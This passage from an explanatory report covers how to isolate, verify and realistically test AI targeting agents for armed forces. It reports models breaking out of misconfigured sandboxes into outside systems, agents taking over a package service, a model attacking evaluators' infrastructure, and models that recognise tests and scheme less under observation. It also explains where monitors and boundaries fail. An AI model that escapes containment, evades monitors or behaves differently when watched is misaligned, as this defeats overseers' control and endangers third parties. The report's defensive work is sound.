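5. **The scenario supplies the outcome.** If an evaluator approves a strike, a program might report 40 minutes later that the launcher had already moved. The agent's job is only to recommend, so the design contains no weapons interface, not even a stand-in.
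6. **People control what leaves.** Evaluators read the full transcripts on site, because these contain real intelligence. A second person reviews the scores before anyone takes them out on paper or on a disc that can be written only once.
7. **Staff wipe the environment.** If the agent passes, the armed force installs a clean copy from the supplier. The tested copy, with its memory of the scenario, never enters service.

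The evaluators might want to send transcripts to a larger analysis centre over a second one-way link. This is safe only if no route leads from the centre to the live network. Otherwise, data could travel from the live network to the test environment, then to the centre and back to the live network, even if both one-way links worked correctly.

Each layer is there to stop a different failure:

| Layer | Failure it should stop | What could still get past it |
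|---|---|---|
| Guard on the export | Secret details reach people without clearance | A detail in a field with the wrong label |
| One-way link | The agent queries or changes the live database | Planted instructions in a genuine report |
| Default-deny firewall | The agent reaches the log server or another run | Misuse of the two permitted connections |
| Virtual machine | Code written by the agent takes over the host computer | An undiscovered flaw in the virtual machine software |
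| Test accounts and certificates | A password or key from the test works on a live system | A live password that someone left in a settings file |
| Signed test messages | A live system accepts an invented order | A person who retypes the order |
| No weapons interface | An approval in the test moves a real weapon | A person who mistakes the recommendation for a real one |
| Review of results | A disc carries secrets or malicious files out | Something the reviewer doesn't recognise |

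Anthropic has acknowledged that before July 2026 it relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a monitor that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. The targeting test would benefit from a similar monitor, preferably set up so that the run stops if the monitor fails.

The extra layers make it harder for one ordinary mistake to cause harm. Suppose an engineer copies a settings file from the live system and forgets that it contains a live password and the real database's address. The agent finds both and tries to change a target record. The firewall blocks the request because the address isn't on its list of allowed addresses. If another engineer has switched the firewall off to fix a fault, the request still can't travel back through the one-way link.

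But one careless connection can defeat several layers at once. If a contractor plugs a maintenance laptop into both networks, the laptop bypasses the link and perhaps the firewall. The separate test accounts would normally still protect the live database, but in this case the agent already has a live password, so the database would accept its change as legitimate.

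## How can operators verify that the separation holds?

Operators have to check the environment they actually have, which may differ from the one they designed. For example, a contractor might plug a laptop into two networks, creating a connection that appears on neither network's diagram. This can happen after the first check, so operators have to keep checking. Most of this work is routine. Staff list the paths into and out of the environment, try to use the forbidden ones, watch the boundary during the test and read the records afterwards.

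### Before the test

Staff first need an inventory of every path across the boundary. They can build it from the design documents, the equipment settings and a walk around the building. The most useful findings are discrepancies between these sources. A cable missing from the documents is an obvious problem, and so is a firewall rule that nobody on the team can explain.

Some connections rarely appear on drawings. Most servers contain a small second computer for remote maintenance, which often has its own network socket and keeps running when the server is off. Laptops and printers usually have Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Removing the radio is more reliable than disabling it in a menu, because an update might enable it again. A radio sweep finds only devices that transmit during the sweep. Removable disks need serial numbers and a register so staff can tell at the end whether any are missing. The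 inventory should also name everyone with an account on both sides, since any of them could carry something across.

Staff then compare the settings with the approved design. They should export the settings from the running equipment, because the copy in the office may be months old. They also need to look for credentials that work on both sides. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. If someone leaves a short-lived password in a settings file, it will probably have expired by the time an agent finds it.

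Documents don't help if people misunderstand each other, as Anthropic and Irregular did. They could have found out in seconds that their test environment was online by trying to open a public web page from inside it. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

A connection check attempts the connections that the design forbids and confirms that they fail. Suppose 20 test machines must not reach 50 outside addresses. TCP, the protocol behind most network connections, has 65,535 usable ports, or numbered channels, so a complete TCP check takes about 65.5 million attempts, or less than two hours at 10,000 attempts a second. Other protocols need their own checks.

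An attempt to cross the boundary can also fail for a reason unrelated to the separation, such as the target being switched off. Staff can rule this out by putting a listening computer just outside the boundary and confirming that a permitted message reaches it. They then send the forbidden messages and check the listener's records as well as the sender's, because a message can arrive even if the reply gets lost. The listener stands in for the live system, so a successful attempt does no harm.

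The services that the agent is allowed to use need a different check. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) suggests picking one of them and trying to make it expose a "canary" secret, a fake password planted for the test. If the fake password leaks, a real one could too.

Scripts test only for the weaknesses that their writers thought of, so Anthropic also wants evaluators to use the model itself. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses. Evaluators then tell it to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They supervise it closely and keep the exercise offline, ideally inside a second sandbox, because a successful escape would otherwise be the accident they are trying to prevent. Anthropic recommends running this test at length because the evaluation itself may involve thousands of runs.

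A successful escape proves that the separation has a flaw, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the model may have stopped too early or missed a flaw that a later model would find.

### Reachability analysis

Checking connections one at a time can miss a route that passes through several machines. Reachability analysis finds such routes by working out everything that data leaving a given point could eventually reach. Consider four systems:

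test host → package server → update server → command network

The test host has an indirect path to the command network, although no cable joins the two and each connection along the path looks reasonable to the person who maintains it. The package server supplies software to the test host and exchanges files with the update server, which also sends software to the command network. An analyst can find this path by starting with a set containing only the test host and repeatedly adding every system that a member of the set can send data to. The first round adds the package server, the second adds the update server and the third adds the command network.

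In symbols, if *R*₀ contains only the test host, then *R*ₖ₊₁ is *R*ₖ plus every system *v* with an arrow *u* → *v* from some *u* in *R*ₖ. The calculation ends when a round adds nothing. With *N* systems, it takes at most *N* rounds, so a computer can finish quickly for a network of thousands of machines.

The package server needs to receive files from the update server but not to send anything back, so the operators can replace that connection with a one-way link whose transmitter is on the update server. The arrow then points from the update server to the package server. When the analyst repeats the calculation, the set grows to include the package server and then stops. Changing only one of the three connections has put the command network out of reach.

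A firewall rule that let only the update server open connections would not have been enough, because replies can carry data. The analyst would still have had to keep both arrows.

Analysts should also run the calculation backwards to find everything that can send data into the test. If the command network reports its software versions to the update server, for example, those reports could pass through the one-way link to the package server and then to the test host. They can't change anything on the command network, but they might contain secrets.

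This method assumes that every machine will pass on anything it receives. Package software wouldn't normally forward a command to an update server, but OpenAI's agents took over a package service and made it do things its designers had not intended. The drawback is that a strict analysis of a large organisation may find that nearly everything can reach nearly everything else. Reviewers then have to decide which machines they trust to block traffic, and they should record those decisions because the result depends on them.

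Some routes work only for an agent that has the right password, so analysts can add passwords to the set. One rule might be that anyone who controls the log server gets the administrator's password, and another that anyone who has that password and controls the package server gains control of the update server. Analysts then apply the rules until nothing new appears. Security researchers call a diagram of these steps an attack graph.

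With a small change, the same calculation gives the minimum number of mistakes that would connect the test to the live system. The analyst assigns each open connection a length of zero and each blocked connection a length of one, then finds the shortest route. In the example with the one-way link, the shortest route has a length of one, because somebody could run an ordinary cable between the package server and the update server to fix a fault. If the update server also refused all traffic from the package server, that route would have a length of two. But a laptop that joins the test network directly to the command network still creates a route with a length of one, however many firewalls there are between the two networks.

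### Checking the firewall's rules

The arrows in the diagram depend on what the firewalls allow, and long lists of rules are hard to read. Suppose a firewall applies the first rule that fits each packet of data:

1. Let the test network reach the package server on port 443.
2. Let addresses from 10.20.0.0 to 10.20.255.255 reach any address on port 53, which computers use for name lookups.
3. Block everything else.

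The second rule was intended for the offices, but its address range also includes the test network (10.20.5.0 to 10.20.5.255). An evaluator who tries to reach the live database on its usual port will see the connection fail and may conclude that the networks are separate, even though the firewall would let traffic through on port 53.

Testing every possible packet is impossible, because the addresses, ports and protocol number in a standard header take up 104 bits, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. A rule-analysis tool instead treats the rules as a logical formula and searches for any packet from the test network to the live network that the rules would let through. In this example it would find a packet for port 53. If no such packet exists, the tool has proved that these rules block all direct traffic between the two networks. Amazon and Microsoft have used tools of this kind on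 their cloud networks for years.

### During the test

Operators should record all traffic at the boundary, using a device that copies data but cannot send any. The agent should not have access to the recorder, because an agent that can edit the records can hide what it did.

A closed boundary makes alarms much easier to interpret. If the design permits no outgoing traffic, a single outgoing packet is worth investigating. Monitoring the agent's actions is harder. An evaluation with 10,000 runs of 1,000 actions each produces 10 million actions, so a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000 would raise about 1,000 false alarms. After checking hundreds of them, staff may examine the rest less carefully.

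The alarms should cover incoming traffic too. In one test by the AI Security Institute, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and caused no damage.

Operators also need to agree in advance what stops the run. OpenAI's responders correctly traced an alert to their test in June, but the test continued for another week. A rule written beforehand takes that decision away from people who are busy and want the results. Sensible triggers include:

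- any traffic to an address that isn't on the permitted list
- a working credential that the evaluators did not plant
- evidence that a person or organisation in the scenario is real
- the loss of the boundary recorder or the monitor
- a missing disk or an unexplained cable

One named person should have the authority to stop the run without asking anyone, preferably someone who isn't responsible for finishing it on time.

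The emergency shutdown has to work as well. *Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to test it and to make sure operators can isolate systems. Australia has given similar advice to operators of critical infrastructure. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, the Australian advice uses the example of a fictitious electricity company that cuts its links in five stages, starting with remote workers' access and ending with the complete isolation of its control systems. Operators of an AI test would want to cut the outermost link immediately, but they too need to rehearse. They should leave the machines running after cutting the link, because switching them off would erase evidence held in memory.

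### Why monitoring cannot replace the boundary

A monitor has to recognise a harmful action and stop it in time, whereas physically disconnecting a system blocks any action that needs the connection, even one nobody foresaw. Time matters because sending out a stolen password can take a fraction of a second. Anthropic's new monitor addresses this by blocking suspicious actions before they run, but it still has to recognise them, and an earlier monitor mostly failed to do so with Mythos 5.

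Verifying the separation is likely to get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reported that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Monitoring is still worthwhile because boundaries also fail, and without it a failure may go unnoticed for months. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. Before resuming them, it introduced real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also describes its counts of detected cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases, so a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing happened.

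### After the test

Staff should compare the agent's transcript with the traffic recorded at the boundary, because each can reveal something the other doesn't. The transcript might contain a command to contact an outside server that the firewall blocked, which means the boundary worked but the agent tried to cross it. The boundary record might show traffic with no matching command in the transcript, which could come from an automatic update or a program the agent left running.

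Operators who read only a sample of transcripts can easily miss rare failures. In its original review, Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A random 10% sample of those runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six, and a random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and did so after the fact.

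Operators can check every transcript if software does most of the reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search. Software first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the software had flagged. The search found all four known incidents again, so it could at least detect cases like those. But a search covers only the records it is given, and Anthropic's first review had missed an incident because it left out a set of transcripts.

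The staff should repeat the checks after any change, even one that seems unrelated to the boundary. A new software package may need a new firewall rule. A more capable model may find a flaw that its predecessor missed. A repair can also leave a second flaw in place, as OpenAI's repair to its package service did.

Running the full set of checks after every change would be slow, so operators will be tempted to skip them for small ones. But a computer can repeat the connection attempts and the reachability analysis every night, leaving people to inspect the cables, disks and radios.

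### What formal proof adds

Connection attempts test only particular cases, while a formal proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions, including ones no tester thought of. People or AI systems write the proof as a series of logical steps, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

The best-known proofs of separation concern seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which parts of memory each program can use and which programs can send messages to each other. Researchers in Australia proved in 2009 that seL4's code does what its specification describes. In 2011 they proved that a program running on it can change only what its permissions allow, and in 2013 they published a proof about information flow.

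The 2013 result makes it possible to divide one computer into partitions that behave almost like separate machines. Suppose an agent runs in a test partition, a live program runs in another, and the permissions allow no flow from the first to the second. If the computer is run twice, with everything in the live partition starting out the same but the agent behaving differently, the live program must observe exactly the same things both times. The central step, somewhat simplified, is to prove that if two states of the computer look identical from the live partition, they will still look identical after the computer's next operation. Repeating the step extends the result to any number of operations.

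The result requires fixed partitions and a fixed timetable for sharing the processor. It covers memory and messages but not timing, so an agent might still send a signal by slowing down hardware that both partitions use.

DARPA tested seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. The attackers it hired started with control of one virtual machine on the helicopter's mission computer but could not break out into the rest of the system. The result is encouraging, but an armed force that can afford a second computer should still prefer one with no connection to the first, because the separation then doesn't depend on the kernel or on how the processor behaves.

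A proof about source code does not rule out errors introduced by the compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the processor. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), from the blog microkerneldude, explains how researchers extended the seL4 proofs to the compiled program on RISC-V, an open processor design. Users of this version then no longer had to trust the compiler.

### The falling cost of proofs

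The original seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 435 lines of code per person per year, far too slow for most military software.

AI is making formal proofs much cheaper to write. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. The model's tendency to make things up is a serious problem elsewhere, but it does little harm here.

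Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where a test program feeds data into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the programs won't crash or make memory errors on inputs under 64 megabytes in a model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presented a machine-checked proof of how a complete x86 program behaves on Linux.

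These results would be useful for the equipment at a network boundary, though none of them proves that two networks are separate. A cross-domain guard has to read messages from the side it doesn't trust, and an attacker may be able to take it over with a malformed message that corrupts its memory. A proof that rules out memory errors would prevent that kind of attack, but it would not show that the guard's rules are sensible.

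### What proofs leave out

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing how hard the remaining work is, but the point is sound. Suppose a tool proves that no traffic from the test network can reach any address on the list of live systems. If somebody has left a borrowed field computer off the list, that computer may still be exposed even though the proof is valid.

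A bug in an internal component recently made libcrux, a formally verified cryptography library, produce wrong outputs. Symbolic Software (2026), a harsh critic of the library's makers, argued that blaming the component made little difference to users, whose software had failed either way. A week later Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote on the makers' behalf about the need to be precise about what they verify, against which specifications and under what assumptions. A military buyer should ask its suppliers for the same information.

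Formal proofs usually don't cover hardware faults either. In June 1980, a faulty chip turned NORAD's routine line checks into reports of an attack. A proof that the software assembled those messages correctly would not have prevented the false reports, because it would have assumed a working chip.

Proofs also cannot cover what people do around the software. Verified software on every test machine would not have closed the open connection at Irregular. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reported that the models then got into the outside organisations' systems through weak passwords and services that required no login.

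### What do 300 clean trials prove?

Under certain conditions, operators can use a test's record, such as 300 runs without a containment failure, as some evidence that the separation holds.

Suppose each run independently has the same probability *p* of a containment failure. The chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

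After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To lower it to one in 10,000, operators would need 30,000 clean runs. A 1% bound is not very reassuring, because if failures did occur at that rate, another 300 runs would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and 10,000 runs would be expected to produce 100.

The bigger problem is that runs in the same environment aren't independent, because a wrong setting is wrong in all 300. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an environment has an open path, and that an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such a path on each run. If the path exists, there is a 74% chance that all 300 runs miss it. By Bayes' rule, 300 clean runs therefore reduce the probability of an open path only from 10% to 7.6%. If the evaluators then introduce an impossible task and half the agents look for another way to finish it, an open path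 could lead to about 150 escapes in the next 300 runs.

Spreading 300 runs evenly over ten separately built environments helps less than one might expect. If all the runs in an environment succeed or fail together, there are effectively only ten trials, and the upper bound is 26%.

Anthropic's incidents were concentrated at Irregular in this way, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) accordingly describes them as a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". A random sample of 300 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 99% chance of containing no break-in. The resulting 1% bound on the break-in rate would have been correct as an average over all runs, but it would not have revealed that one partner's machines were online.

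The formula also holds only if the next agent behaves like the previous 300. An agent that learns from earlier runs, or finds notes that other agents left behind, may have a much better chance of escaping than the first one. A new model may be better at escaping. An agent that recognises a containment check might behave well during the check and differently afterwards.

Operators can learn more from their trials by varying them. They can rebuild the environment from scratch, have different staff configure it, include tasks that go wrong and use the most capable model available. But a two-hour connection check is usually better evidence of whether a path is open than thousands of runs in which the agent may never have looked for one.

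### A checklist

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of paths | Which connections staff know about, and where the documents and equipment disagree | That nobody has overlooked a connection |
| Inspection of cables, radios and disks | What was present during the inspection | What somebody plugs in or switches on later |
| Comparison of settings with the design | That the equipment matches the approved design | That the design is safe |
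| Forbidden connection attempts | That these particular attempts failed on that day | That every other route is closed |
| Escape attempt by the model | That a hole exists, if the model gets out | That there is no hole, if it doesn't |
| Reachability analysis | That no chain of listed connections leads to a live system | Anything about connections missing from the list |
| Firewall rule analysis | That the rules block every packet of a given kind | That all traffic passes through the firewall |
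| Formal proof of a kernel or guard | That the software has the stated property in every case the model covers | That the hardware works, the assumptions hold or people follow the rules |
| Boundary recording and alarms | That traffic crossed a point that operators were watching | That nothing crossed elsewhere |
| Rehearsed shutdown | That staff can cut the connection, and how long it takes | That they will notice a problem in time |
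| Review of logs and transcripts | What happened in the runs that staff recorded and searched | What happened in missing or altered records |
| *n* clean trials | A failure rate below about 3/*n*, if the trials are independent and alike | Safety with a shared misconfiguration, an adaptive agent or a new model |

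## How can a disconnected test be realistic?

A test environment can pass every isolation check and still give evaluators a poor idea of how an agent will behave in service. The invented reports may be too tidy, or the people approving the agent's proposals may be engineers with plenty of time instead of tired officers. Armed forces usually address this by testing equipment the way troops will use it, which for an AI agent seems to mean testing it on the live network.

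### The case for live testing

Operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can do their jobs with a piece of equipment, so testers want realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational cyber tests to have representative users and an "operationally representative environment", which can include network defenders, the help desk and other systems that exchange data with the equipment under test. A sealed copy of the equipment with no other systems around it would not qualify, although a representative environment does not have to be live.

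AI makes the objection stronger. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI, says that models commonly depend on the systems around them in ways that are hard to anticipate. Testers therefore have to evaluate a model together with its users and the rest of the system, and keep evaluating it after it enters service. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that small changes in input can alter a model's output, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. For example, a model might respond differently to a simulated report that is slightly neater than a real one.

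These documents offer little specific help with language-model agents, because the manual excludes generative AI and the guidebook leaves it for a later edition. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns of unrealistic data and unknown performance in untested scenarios, but it leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, so none of these documents covers a language-model agent that only recommends targets.

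*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the think tank CNAS, warns of a different problem: technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. An agent could find 95% of the launchers in a test and still be useless to officers who cannot tell why it picked them. The report calls for operators to work with developers from early on, but also for the Pentagon to supply shared, validated simulators, so it supports both sides of this argument.

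The best evidence for live testing comes from exercises such as Scarlet Dragon, a series the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps has run since 2020. According to Breaking Defense's *Army's Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026), staff in the spring 2026 exercise found several problems with how data moved to and from TITAN, a new ground station for intelligence. An officer also said that logistics reports could be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time they reached corps headquarters. A simulator where every truck reports its fuel instantly would make an agent that plans resupply look better than it is.

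Some of these exercises include weapons units. In December 2025, a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while practising rapid deployment by air, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*.

The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office runs the Global Information Dominance Experiments about every 90 days. In the thirteenth, in April 2025, staff connected several companies' generative AI tools to existing operational work and left some data-sharing equipment with Pacific Command for real use. Officials argued for experimenting "on live networks, with live data, with daily users", according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes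 behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025). A defence official would not tell DefenseScoop who had made the AI tools or what they were for.

Integration is a large part of the appeal. MeriTalk reports that the office started a spin-off series, GIDE X, to deal with integration problems that keep operators from fully using what the larger experiments produce. Wartime use goes further. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes technologists building software beside US Transportation Command's staff during the Iran war.

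These accounts come mostly from the organisers, and none compares a live exercise with a good disconnected test. Still, the exercises plausibly uncovered faults that a laboratory would have missed. Most of the faults they describe concern the incoming data or the way people work. Evaluators can study both without letting an agent's output reach a live system, and the alternatives to live testing depend on this.

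### Real missiles, taken out of service

The US Air Force takes a few of its Minuteman III nuclear missiles out of service and tests them in their own silos with real launch commands. The test, called Simulated Electronic Launch Minuteman, covers everything from daily operations to the signal that would ignite the first stage.

Schochenmaier and Lebens (2016), in *Team Minot validates deterrent capability*, describe a test of six missiles at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Nottingham (2024), in *Proving Credibility*, adds details from a later test of four silos at the same base. Together they give this sequence:

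1. The wing takes two launch control centres and the chosen missiles off alert.
2. Crews remove the operational panels in the launch centres and install test panels.
3. Maintenance staff physically isolate the launch centres and silos from the rest of the squadron. Commands from this "mini-squadron" cannot reach an operational site.
4. Staff fit mechanical barriers, test cables and other safety equipment, so that each missile can go through the launch sequence without leaving its silo.
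5. The wing's crisis action team confirms that every site is safe, and quality inspectors take a last look at the configuration.
6. Crews send the launch commands. In 2024, they sent some from a Navy E-6B aircraft, which can launch the missiles if the underground centres cannot.
7. Maintenance staff carry out the work needed after the test.

In 2016, the test took two days, and maintenance before and after it took more than 1,500 working hours, or about 250 for each missile. Davies reports in *91st Missile Wing successfully tests readiness, reliability* that the base ran another test on 3 June 2026 with an independent test group from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California.

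The last-look inspection takes little effort compared with the rest of the work, and a similar one might have caught the connectors that India's missile crew left attached in 2022. The aircraft is harder to isolate because cutting cables does not stop a radio command. Nottingham does not explain what keeps the aircraft's commands away from operational missiles.

The simulated launch cannot show whether a missile would fly. The Air Force tests that separately by launching unarmed missiles from Vandenberg. Together, the two kinds of test cover most of the sequence without anyone sending a launch command to an armed missile that is free to fly.

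An armed force could take a rocket launcher and its command post off the operational network, remove the rockets and let an agent use the real software and controls. Such a test would be expensive but affordable, and it would show whether the launcher responds correctly to the agent's orders.

It would be less useful for judging whether those orders are sensible. Missile crews follow a fixed procedure, and a launch centre can do most of its job with very little outside information. But a targeting agent depends on a constant supply of reports, and a copy of Maven would lose its many data sources and users as soon as it was disconnected from the network.

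### An AI pilot inside separate limits

The X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software, shows how engineers can confine an AI agent without relying on the agent to behave well. Its tests are not disconnected, because the aircraft really flies, and the agents that fly it are different from the language-model agents in Agent Network.

A separate safety system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it installed AI in 2022. The school's chief test pilot said that every AI flight had been "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

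The agents had learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. Engineers added those rules before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. An agent trained without them could win simulated fights with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft.

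The team then made the tests more realistic in steps. In December 2022, the agents flew the real aircraft against simulated opponents. In Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, an official called live flights "critical" for checking the difference between the simulator and the air. By the time dogfights against human pilots began in 2023, the agents had flown 21 test missions, and the pilots on board had never needed to take over. In those dogfights, the X-62A flew defensively before it attacked. In April 2026, an agent used live infrared data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

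Safety limits can also spoil a test. If the system disengages the agent early, evaluators do not find out what the agent would have done near the limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe software that takes over gradually. Engineers express each limit as a number that stays positive while the aircraft is safe. For a minimum altitude, it is

*h* = current altitude − minimum altitude

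With several limits, the software uses the smallest *h*. It continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre at that moment, in this case a level 180-degree turn. As the predicted safety margin shrinks, a weight λ rises from 0 to 1, and the software blends the two commands. In simplified form, the aircraft receives

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Suppose the pilot rolls towards a boundary at 40 degrees per second and the backup manoeuvre is a roll of 10 degrees per second the other way. With λ at 0.8, the blend is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so the aircraft stops rolling.

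Singletary and colleagues tested this on the X-62A in September 2024, with a pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The software passed all 14 test points over five flights, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. Because a human gave the commands, the flights are only indirect evidence about AI pilots.

An equivalent of these flight limits would be hard to build for a targeting agent. Engineers could cap the number of proposals per hour or reject any outside a given area, but no instrument measures whether a building is a lawful target the way an altimeter measures height. Flight limits also do not control what data an agent sends. The X-62A's next upgrade adds "modern network data communications", according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. An agent could stay within every altitude limit and still send a false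 report over that connection.

### Recorded data, simulators and shadow testing

Evaluators can test a targeting agent with recorded data, a simulator or a live feed that carries nothing back, but each is unrealistic in a different way.

**Recorded data** preserve late reports, duplicates and misspelt place names. Evaluators can replay the same day many times to compare models fairly. The Pentagon's AI test manual requires an independent set of test data that developers never see and that allows for erroneous inputs. Withheld recordings could supply much of this data.

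But a recording cannot respond to the agent. If the agent asks for a second drone pass over a truck and nobody ordered one on the day, there is no footage to show it. If the agent has a 10% chance at each step of doing something the recording does not cover, only 35% of runs would still match the recording after 10 steps, and 12% after 20. The model may also have learned how the events turned out if public accounts of them were in its training data.

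**Simulators** can respond to an agent's actions, and they let evaluators stage events that nobody wants to happen, such as a missile attack. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that more of what an agent learns carries over to reality when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. However, a simulator contains only the problems somebody thought to include. DOT&E wants testers to combine digital models with live data collection so that they can correct the models. After Scarlet Dragon, for example, engineers could delay simulated logistics reports by 18 to 24 hours and put errors in some of them. This would reproduce a known fault, but the agent could still fail on one that nobody has noticed.

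**Shadow testing** can expose an agent to these unknown faults because the agent receives today's real reports. A one-way link prevents its proposals from travelling back, and evaluators can compare them with what officers decided.

The comparison gives evaluators limited information. Suppose the agent proposes 100 targets and officers who never see the proposals strike 60 of them. The evaluators may learn what happened at those 60. For the other 40, they may not know whether the agent was wrong, the officers missed something or no aircraft was available. The one-way link also prevents the agent from requesting data, so the test does not measure how well it searches.

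Shadow testing also cannot measure whether officers would trust the agent too much. An armed force could put a second team of officers in a separate room with the same live feed and have them work with the agent, using a dummy command system. That would test how officers use the agent much better, but it needs a second staff, and those officers would know that nobody could die because of their decisions.

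### Would the agent know that it was in a test?

The agent might also know that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

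The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differed. Both studies asked the models to identify tests, and a model that can do so when asked may not do so unprompted while working.

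Researchers have also looked for cases where models recognize a test without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic tried to read Claude's internal states. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from one coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Evaluators who only search transcripts for statements such as "this is a test" would therefore miss many cases.

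It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception. Models took more covert actions when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and fewer when researchers added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effects varied in size and direction between models. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction to test results.

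Vishwarupe and colleagues define the difference that matters as

ED = *P*ₜ − *P*_d

where *P*ₜ is the rate of some behaviour under test-like conditions and *P*_d is the rate under conditions like those of real use. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the highest acceptable rate in real use is 10%. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests, the real rate is 25%, so the model passes a test that it should have failed.

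Running the same test more times would not reveal this. Mixing test-like and realistic runs would help only if evaluators reported the misbehavior rate for each separately. In an even mix, a model that misbehaves in every realistic run and no test-like run has the same average as one that misbehaves in half of each.

### Does isolation give the test away?

Isolation itself can probably make a test easier to recognise, though no published study appears to have measured this. An agent might notice that web requests fail, that nobody else has logged in for a week or that every record dates from the same afternoon. Names in network settings could also reveal who runs the test, as they did to AISI's sandboxed agent.

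A missing internet connection should be a weaker clue that the AI is being tested in military work, because many classified networks normally have none. Evaluators can remove other clues by copying the live system's names, clutter and user activity.

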